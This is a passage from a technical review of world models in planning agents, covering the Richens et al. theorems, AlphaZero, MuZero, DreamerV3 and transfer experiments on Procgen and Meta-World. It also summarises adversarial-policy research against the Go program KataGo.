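Richens, Abel and colleagues move to environments where actions change the state. They assume a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and acts deterministically.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A goal may be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

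For n greater than 1, such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.0075 at n = 10,001. For the same transition, even an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one (δ = 0.9) has an error of at most about 0.07 at n = 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the event can happen.

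The proof uses goals that force the agent to commit to a prediction. For example, suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7. The agent must press a blue or red button, then pull the lever ten times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the hatch opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the hatch opens more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome it is aiming for.

For k = 6, the better choice is more than six openings, which has a probability of 0.65. For k = 7, the better choice is at most seven, which has a probability of 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches from red to blue at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. More pulls make the estimate more precise, but they also make the goal deeper, which is why n appears in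 the bound. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at goals of this kind, not at every conceivable task.

Richens, Abel and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for myopic agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can act optimally just by knowing which action is most likely to work, so its choices don't usefully narrow down the actual probabilities.

In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities could be recovered with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. Such failures violate the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method may therefore tolerate uneven competence, at least in small environments that the agent observes fully. Later theoretical work includes *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and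 Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which concerns decisions under uncertainty.

### From one environment to another

In the 2025 theorem, a "general" agent is one that can pursue many goals in one environment with fixed rules, which is the second degree of novelty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a language model that simulates environments for other agents, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, a claim that is easy to read too broadly.

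The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. A huge table listing the best action for every history and every goal up to depth n would meet all the theorem's conditions, so one could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from it. Yet an agent using the table would only be looking up answers. The theorem therefore cannot be used to distinguish a compact planner from a vast collection of habits.

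The theorem also has no direct implications for an environment with different dynamics. It recovers the probabilities of the environment where the agent met the standard of competence. If the floor turns to ice, an agent that relies on an accurate model of the dry floor will overshoot. How much of the model remains useful depends on how much the two environments share, which the theorem does not measure.

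Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose a machine's temperature and a warning light always change together within one time step. An agent needs only the probabilities of their joint changes to reach any goal that involves them. It doesn't need to know whether the heat turns on the light or the light heats the machine. But it does need to know this to predict whether the temperature will still rise if someone disconnects the light.

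The 2024 theorem covers changes of this sort. Its converse also holds: a correct causal network is enough to work out the best policy after an intervention, provided the agent knows what the intervention was. An agent that steps onto ice for the first time usually has to discover this for itself. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the set of variables, such as a switch from chess to Go.

Together, the theorems count against the idea that an agent could become very flexible without learning anything about how its environment works. They do little to strengthen or weaken the argument from simplicity, because they concern the information a policy contains, not the procedure that produces it.

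### Evidence that would separate the two pictures

If an agent plans with a compact procedure, a single correction to its model should change many decisions. Suppose an agent that never encountered ice in training slips a few times in an icy maze. A planner that has corrected its model should choose better routes to goals throughout the maze, including goals it has not tried since the floor froze. An agent with a large stock of habits should improve mainly on the routes it has tried. Experimenters could adapt the either-or goals from the 2025 proof to test whether the agent's choices fit one consistent set of transition probabilities before the slips and another after them.

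Broader training would also help show whether agents learn to search or mostly accumulate heuristics. Under Hubinger and colleagues' model, search should take over once training includes enough situations, and scores on unfamiliar tasks should then depend less on how closely those tasks resemble the training tasks. If agents mostly accumulate heuristics, their scores should continue to depend on what the training set covers, as they did for Pruthi and colleagues' networks.

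Accurate prediction on familiar data does not show whether a network will predict well under new conditions. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), networks trained to predict planetary motion fitted ellipses when given 100 past observations and computed gravitational forces when given only two. Both methods gave accurate predictions, but they would differ if, for example, a collision knocked a planet into a different orbit. A network that computes forces from the two latest positions should soon be accurate again, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 will keep making errors while those positions include some from the old orbit.

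## AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3: one method, separate training

The best-known planning agents come from algorithms that work in many environments, but their developers trained a new network from random weights for every game or task. AlphaZero learned three board games, its successor MuZero learned those and 57 Atari video games, and DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, from walking robots to Minecraft. Because each network was trained separately, these results show that the learning methods apply widely but don't show whether a trained agent's planning competence transfers to other environments.

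### AlphaZero: search with the true rules

AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. On its own, the network would be a reactive policy that plays the most probable move.

AlphaZero plans with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The search favours moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. The designers supply the rules of the game, which determine the position after each move, the legal replies and whether the game is over. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search includes this value in the averages for the moves that led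 there. Finally, the search returns its own move probabilities π, based on how often it tried each move.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. When a game ends with result z (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Search usually improves on the network's initial predictions, so training the network to match the search results gives the next search a better starting point.

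Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs. It won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 and lost 40 against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

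AlphaZero's chess network overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 training steps, and its shogi network overtook Elmo after 110,000. The Go network needed 165,000 steps to pass an earlier version of AlphaGo. Each network started from random weights. The designers used the same settings for every game except the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

### MuZero: a model of what matters for the search

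AlphaZero cannot plan in a game whose rules nobody has programmed into it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the supplied rules with three learned functions:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network.
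- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), estimates action probabilities and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board position.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. At each one, it picks the action a with the highest

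Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)].

Q is the average value the search has found for the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P is the probability from the prediction function, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions. With c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, the bracket stays close to 1.25 in searches of the size MuZero used.

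Suppose there are two actions and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried action A 81 times, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.6, and action B 19 times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.4. Action A scores 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69 and action B scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the search tries B next even though its average value is lower. B's bonus shrinks with each try, and if its average value stays at 0.5, the search returns to A after seven more tries.

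When a simulation reaches a new hidden state, the prediction function estimates that state's value. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to this estimate and updates Q for each action taken. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, then chose an action with probability proportional to its visit count.

To train the three functions together, MuZero takes a stored sequence of real play, feeds the actions through the dynamics function for K = 5 steps, and compares its predictions with what followed. Training minimises

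Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. The three ℓ terms measure errors in reward, value and policy. The reward target u is the reward the agent actually received, and the policy target π comes from the search, as in AlphaZero. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

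This formula does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or screen. MuZero's model only needs to be value-equivalent, meaning that a sequence of actions from the same real situation should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. Planning in the model can then work as well as planning in the real game, even if the model leaves out most of what is on the screen.

This economy could be a drawback when the goal changes. In a maze with coloured floor tiles where only reaching the exit earns a reward, a value-equivalent model may leave out the colours, because they don't affect the reward. If the agent then has to find a blue tile, the model may be unable to predict which moves lead to one, although the rules of movement are the same. So a planner's knowledge of an environment may not carry over to a new goal, even at the second degree of novelty, if the reward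 in training didn't depend on the relevant details.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. For Atari, researchers usually rescale scores so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. On this scale, MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. A more data-efficient version had a median of 731% after 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with that budget.

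Researchers could test transfer between Atari games directly. MuZero receives the screen in the same format in every game and chooses from at most 18 actions, so a network trained on one game could be run on another without changing its inputs or outputs. This would be a test of the third degree, with new rules but the same controls and observations. The 57 scores instead measure how well the method learns each game from the beginning.

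### DreamerV3: a policy trained in imagination

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3. It is a background planner, so unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, it acts without search.

Its world model is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory h from one moment to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The code z is a compressed description of an observation. During real play, an encoder produces it from the memory and the current image. A second component learns to predict the same code from the memory alone. Once its predictions are good enough, the model can use them in place of the encoder's codes to simulate what would follow from a series of actions. The model also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the original observation.

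DreamerV3 starts from situations in its stored experience and imagines about 15 steps ahead. A policy network, the actor, chooses the imagined actions, while a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined state. Working backwards from the last step, training computes a return for each state:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. With λ = 0.95, the return depends mostly on imagined rewards and partly on the critic's estimates. At the final step, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards beyond the imagined horizon. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with higher returns, and during real play the agent simply samples an action from the actor.

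Much of the work went into making one configuration suit tasks with very different scales. A point in one game may be worth 1 and in another 10,000, which would normally call for different training settings. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and 1,000,000 into about 13.8. It also rescales returns before training the actor.

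Hafner and colleagues evaluated DreamerV3 on over 150 tasks in eight groups of benchmarks. They kept the learning settings fixed, but used a smaller network for control tasks and adjusted the amount of training per step of experience to each benchmark's budget. DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari with a budget of 200 million frames. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, it outperformed earlier agents while using a tenth as much experience as they did.

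In Minecraft, DreamerV3 had to obtain a diamond, which requires a sequence of 12 items, including wood, a crafting table, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents without human demonstrations for 100 million steps each, or about 100 days of game time. All ten found at least one diamond, and none of the agents trained with other methods did. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. It also received a reward the first time it obtained each of the 12 items in an episode, so it did not have to discover the whole sequence from a single reward at the end.

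Each Minecraft episode takes place in a newly generated world, so the agents faced new layouts. But every agent practised in thousands of other worlds with the same rules and the same 12 rewards. This is a demanding test of planning competence at the first degree of novelty, but it provides little evidence about the higher degrees. The Procgen results need similar care because the agents trained on an unlimited set of levels rather than a small fixed set.

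DreamerV3's model might be easier to reuse than MuZero's because it learns to reconstruct observations. When Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the model, they found that performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. Learning to reconstruct the maze encourages the model to encode the colour of the tiles, so a new actor could in principle learn to find blue tiles by training on the model's simulated experience. The benchmark scores do not test this, since each task had its own model. Hafner and colleagues list training a single world model across domains as future research.

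### One set of weights for many tasks

Other researchers have trained one world model on many tasks at once. TD-MPC2 is a planning agent for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on each joint of a robot. It learns a world model and uses it to optimise short sequences of actions when it acts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its developers ran it on 104 tasks with one configuration, as with DreamerV3. In a separate experiment, they trained a single agent on 80 tasks, and performance rose steadily as they increased the size of its model from 1 million to 317 million parameters.

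The second experiment is more relevant to transfer, because the same weights control both a walking robot and a robot arm. Scores on the 80 training tasks show that one network can learn them all, but they don't show whether it would learn another task more easily. Testing that would require fine-tuning the network on held-out tasks.

Separate training remains common. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) presents a faster version of TD-MPC2 and evaluates it on 103 tasks with the same settings, but fits its components separately for each task and each repeated run.

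Some later world models do share weights across games, with mixed results. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, a single agent for 26 Atari games, and compares it with 26 separate UniZero agents, which have a different design. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. This can happen when sharing weights raises scores greatly in a few games and lowers them in most. The paper attributes the lower median mainly to a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual mechanics, such as *Private Eye*.

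ScaleZero's developers interpret the higher mean as positive transfer of general knowledge, such as how objects move. This is plausible, but ScaleZero also differs in architecture from the single-task agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing one model across games. ScaleZero also trained on all 26 games, so any benefit came from transfer between training tasks, which is weaker evidence than success on a game it had never played.

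Changing the form of the observations can also cause difficulties. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) proposes a modular world model for multitask learning from images and compares it with a version of TD-MPC2 adapted to images. That version succeeded in only 25.3% of attempts on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. The low score may reflect the paper's adaptation as much as any limit of TD-MPC2.

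### A superhuman planner in unfamiliar positions

Planning competence can fail even within one game whose exact rules are built into the planner. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search. They trained an adversary specifically to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict its moves, but had no access to the weights.

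When KataGo played without search, their first adversary got it to pass too early and lose on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

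The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by planning better in general. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go to determine which position follows each move, but it cannot play out every continuation to the end. It relies on the network to identify promising moves and to estimate the values of the positions where it stops. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it will be captured, the search can repeat that mistake across thousands of positions, and searching deeper helps only if some simulations reach the capture.

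The positions count as new layouts, the first degree of novelty, since the rules, goal and controls stay the same. But they are far from typical, because the adversary's training selected for positions that KataGo misjudges. The result shows large gaps in KataGo's competence, but it doesn't estimate how often KataGo would fail in unfamiliar positions chosen at random.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in use by KataGo's developer, who had begun starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the result. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the original architecture was to blame. The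 first two defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on, but new adversaries beat all three defended programs.

The table gives the adversaries' win rates when the Go programs searched for different lengths of time. A visit is one simulation in the tree search.

| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | No search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
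| The same network | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same network | 1,000,000 | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same network | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same network | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
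| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same program, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search helped in every direct comparison, and sometimes a great deal. After the nine rounds of training, raising the budget from 512 to 4,096 visits nearly eliminated one adversary's wins. But the final-round adversary, which received more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The 2022 network lost most of its games even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. (Each of that network's two largest budgets has only 50 games behind it, so those percentages are approximate.)

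Most of the successful new attacks varied the size of the original ring or the arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas the networks' defences did not transfer smoothly between them. Training on some rings taught the networks to handle similar ones but did not give them a reliable way to judge whether a ring was in danger.

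## Controlled comparisons of planning and reactive agents

Researchers measure how much planning contributes to an agent's success by comparing agents that differ only in whether they plan. Most of the careful comparisons use MuZero, which searches to compute training targets, to choose moves during training and to choose moves at test time. Experimenters can switch off each use of search separately and measure how much performance drops.

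### What search contributes when nothing changes

Hamrick and colleagues compared MuZero with and without search on eight tasks. These were 9×9 Go, two Atari games, three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, Minipacman (a small version of *Ms. Pacman* with computer-generated mazes), and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Without search, the agent took its moves straight from the policy network, which gives a probability for each action, and computed its training targets by looking one step ahead. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

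| Version | Training targets | Moves in training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Search for learning only | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Search for data only | One step ahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Search throughout training | Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
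| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

The one-step version still uses its model a little, so it is a minimal-planning baseline rather than a purely reactive agent. Adding search to one part of training raised the median by 20 points or slightly more, and adding it to both parts brought the median to 90.3%. Search at test time added only the remaining tenth.

An agent that searches throughout training but not at test time acts on a reactive policy when tested. On six of the eight tasks, this policy achieved at least 87% of full MuZero's score. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, while the version without search at test time won 40%. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, that version achieved only a third of full MuZero's score.

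The medians don't show how much results differed between tasks. In Sokoban, using search only to collect data achieved nothing, while using it only to compute targets reached 69%. In Acrobot, using search only to collect data reached 28%, while using it only to compute targets achieved nothing.

Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with a search only two steps deep did reasonably well. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little reasoning, including some that seem to demand it. If so, search may add little at test time because the policy network has already learned what the task requires. That finding would then not extend to harder planning problems.

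### More search, a perfect model and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues next let their trained agents search more, using up to 625 simulations per move, whereas most had trained with 10 to 50. They left out Go because Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that more search helps there. The usual amount of search improved scores by 7.4 percentage points over no search. But at 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual amount, possibly because the model's errors build up along longer imagined paths.

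To test how much the model's errors limited the gain, they replaced the model with the game's own simulator, which predicts every step correctly. The median gain was still only about two points. Scores in *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled at 625 simulations, but there the simulator contained information a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Changing the search method hurt performance much more. Breadth-first search tries every move at one depth before going deeper, and it ignores the policy network's suggestions. With five steps of this search, the agent tries each of Sokoban's five possible moves once, then takes the one with the highest estimated value. This agent did far worse than one that simply followed the policy network. The same happened with the true simulator, so errors in the model cannot explain the result. The likely cause is poor value estimates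 for moves the policy rarely makes.

In the last experiment, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and were tested in new ones, either from the same generator or from a hand-made design based on *Ms. Pacman*. When agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. Even at their best, the agents scored far below agents trained on the kind of maze used in the test.

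Hamrick and colleagues call the result a puzzle. Search fails when the policy and value estimates guiding it don't generalise, even with a perfect model, but if they do generalise, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. This doubt about models seems too strong, since search at test time made a large difference in Go. But the maze results suggest that search can make up for only a small part of what the network hasn't learned.

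These findings all concern one algorithm, which Hamrick and colleagues trained on one task at a time in environments that were mostly predictable and fully visible.

### New levels in Procgen

Anand and colleagues ran a broader test of new layouts on the 16 Procgen games, whose levels differ in maps, terrain and backgrounds. For each game, they trained an agent on 500 levels at the harder of two difficulty settings and tested it on unseen levels. Scores run from 0 to 1.

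One study compared MuZero with a reactive control, a Q-learning agent with the same architecture. A third, intermediate agent was the Q-learning agent with an added model that predicts five steps ahead. It learned this model alongside its action values but did not plan with it.

| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
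| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive learning | 0.64 |

MuZero beat Q-learning by 0.14. Requiring the Q-learning agent to learn a model closed 0.09 of that gap, and planning with the model accounted for the other 0.05. Training a network to predict future rewards and values seems to teach it more useful features of the game, even if the agent never uses those predictions to search. Planning therefore explains only part of the advantage that model-based agents have on new levels.

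The last three agents in the table use self-supervision, extra training on predictions that don't involve rewards. In image reconstruction, the agent predicts what the screen will show. In contrastive learning, it learns to distinguish between a frame that actually followed and an unrelated one. In self-predictive learning, it predicts its own later internal state. The best of these methods added another 0.14, nearly three times the gain from planning.

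Anand and colleagues looked for the reason by turning MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In the game *Chaser*, plain MuZero tracked only the current exact position of the player's character. With reconstruction, it could predict the position several steps ahead. Although the character's position clearly affects the reward, the network had not learned to predict it from rewards alone.

Self-supervision also worked better with varied data. It barely helped agents trained on 10 levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. When two agents scored equally on their training levels, the one with self-supervision usually did better on new levels, so the benefit was not just faster learning. Most of these figures come from only three training runs per agent. New Procgen levels also keep the rules of the old ones, so they do not test transfer to games with different rules.

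### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues then tested agents on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the easiest version, ML-1, only the goal position is new at test time, and both MuZero and Q-learning scored perfectly or almost perfectly. In ML-10, agents train on 10 tasks and are tested on five different ones. In ML-45, they train on 45 and are tested on the other five.

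The agents did not learn the training tasks equally well, so their raw scores on new tasks are hard to compare. A simple correction is to work out the share of success that each agent keeps:

share kept = zero-shot success on unseen tasks / success on training tasks

For MuZero on ML-10, this is 26.5 / 97.6, or about 27%. The last column of the table gives success on the unseen tasks after fine-tuning on them for 10 million steps.

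| Benchmark | Agent | Training tasks | Unseen tasks, zero-shot | Share kept | Unseen tasks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 8% | 80.1% |
| ML-10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 27% | 94.1% |
| ML-45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 19% | 78.1% |
| ML-45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 23% | 76.7% |

MuZero and Q-learning both lost most of their success on unseen tasks. On ML-10, MuZero kept over three times as large a share of its success as Q-learning did, but with 45 training tasks its lead shrank from 19 percentage points to 4.

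The gap between MuZero and Q-learning narrowed partly because Q-learning scored much lower on the 45 training tasks than on the earlier 10, which raises the share of its training success that it keeps on unseen tasks. If we divide its 10.8% success on unseen tasks by its earlier training score of 85.2%, the share is about 13%. But Q-learning's success on unseen tasks also rose, from 6.8% to 10.8%, while MuZero's fell from 26.5% to 17.7%.

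Q-learning's rise fits the view that broad training can partly substitute for planning, since an unseen task is more likely to resemble one of 45 training tasks than one of 10. MuZero's fall is harder to explain, because variety should have helped it too. It may have had too little training on each task, since the same total of 50 million steps allowed about 5 million per task in ML-10 but only 1.1 million in ML-45. With more training, its lead might have recovered.

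The test sets are also very small. With five unseen tasks, each is worth 20 percentage points. An agent could score 6.8% by solving one task about a third of the time, and 26.5% by always solving one task and solving another about a third of the time. A single unseen task that happened to resemble a training task could therefore account for most of MuZero's lead on ML-10. These results do not support the expectation that a planner's advantage grows as training broadens, but the shrinking gap does not prove that planning stops mattering either.

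The fine-tuning results were similar, with MuZero ahead on ML-10 and the two agents about level on ML-45. Both agents learned the new tasks faster than they did from scratch, so the reactive agent had also benefited from its earlier training. Image reconstruction had helped on Procgen but made little difference to zero-shot success here.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons why MuZero did not transfer better. Its model learned from the behaviour of an agent pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. Training on those tasks' rewards may also have caused the model to leave out features that matter only for a new task. Finally, the agent has to discover what a new task rewards, and its memory holds only 15 frames. Even an agent with an excellent model could therefore fail a zero-shot test.

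### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the model's accuracy directly. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three games without randomness: *Cart Pole*, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, *Lunar Lander*, and the Atari game *Breakout*. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards r with the model's predictions r̂:

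error = | Σₖ γᵏ(rₜ₊ₖ − r̂ₜ₊ₖ) |, summed from k = 0 to h − 1.

When the agent followed its usual policy, the error was close to zero over very short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the 5 to 10 steps the model was trained on. So the model was not fully value-equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced its data.

He and colleagues then tried every sequence of four actions, or eight in *Cart Pole*. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can therefore consider an excellent plan and reject it because the model gives it a low value.

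To measure how much planning the model could support on its own, they removed the policy network's suggestions, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model. In *Cart Pole*, the search partly worked, but much less well than with the true simulator. In *Lunar Lander* and *Breakout*, it failed completely.

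With the suggestions restored, planning gave a limited improvement over the policy network alone in *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, and never outperformed it in *Breakout*. The suggestions usually save time, but here they also kept the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. An agent can therefore plan successfully in its training environment even if its model is wrong about most of what it could do there.

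MuZero's formula for choosing which action to simulate shows how strong this influence can be. Suppose the policy network gives action A a probability of 99% and action B a probability of 1%. The environment has changed, so A now has a value of 0, and B also starts at 0 because the search hasn't tried it. With the values equal, only the bonus terms matter, and the search first prefers B when

0.99 / (1 + N) < 0.01,

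where N is the number of times it has tried A. That takes more than 98 simulations. MuZero used 50 per move in Atari, so it would never consider B, however good B was. (This leaves out the random noise that MuZero adds to the probabilities to encourage exploration.)

He et al. did not test their agents in changed environments, but a new goal will often require actions that the old policy avoided, and the model predicts those actions worst. They also studied only the plain form of MuZero, and self-supervision might produce a more accurate model. They suspect that MuZero benefits from its model mainly because learning one improves the network's estimates of policies and values. This agrees with the Procgen result, where learning a model helped an agent that did not plan with it.

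### Carrying a world model to a new goal

If the problem is that the model learned from the pursuit of particular rewards, one remedy is to train it before introducing task rewards. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first trained agents through curiosity-driven exploration, then fine-tuned them on tasks. The agents therefore began fine-tuning with some information about how their environment worked but none about the tasks.

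The curiosity signal came from two networks. One had fixed random weights and turned each observation into a list of numbers, z. The other learned to output a prediction of z, ẑ, and the agent's reward was the squared prediction error, (z − ẑ)². The error was large for unfamiliar observations and shrank as the agent revisited them, so the agent kept looking for new ones.

The first test used *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. It generates a new world for each episode and has 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools. Walker and colleagues used a planning agent based on MuZero with self-predictive learning, and a Q-learning agent with the same basic architecture. Agents explored for 150 million steps and were then fine-tuned for one million. Because the two agents share many parts, the researchers could explore with one and fine-tune with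 the other.

| Explored with | Fine-tuned with | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 12.7 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 9.3 |
| No exploration phase | MuZero | 8.5 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.9 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 5.0 |

The best result required planning in both phases. When a Q-learning agent took over from MuZero, it could not use the world model and had to discard it, and its final reward was the lowest of all. It did better than the Q-learning-only agent on another measure, which gives more weight to rare achievements. Human experts earn a reward of 14.3, and DreamerV3 earned 11.7 after one million steps with no exploration phase. The best agent outscored DreamerV3 but used about 150 times as much experience.

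MuZero also explored more effectively than Q-learning and unlocked more achievements before it received any reward for them, so part of its advantage may come from having seen more of the game. To isolate the model's contribution, Walker and colleagues reset parts of the agent that had explored with MuZero, then fine-tuned it. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the policy as well lowered it further. Keeping the old reward and value predictions made no difference. Both the dynamics model and the policy learned during exploration therefore helped the agent with the new goals.

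RoboDesk simulates a robot arm at a table, and its nine tasks share the same objects and differ only in the reward. Agents that had first explored with MuZero learned the tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, but their final performance was no better. The earlier exploration helped most on tasks with several steps or difficult handling, such as lifting an upright block, and helped little on easy ones, such as opening a drawer.

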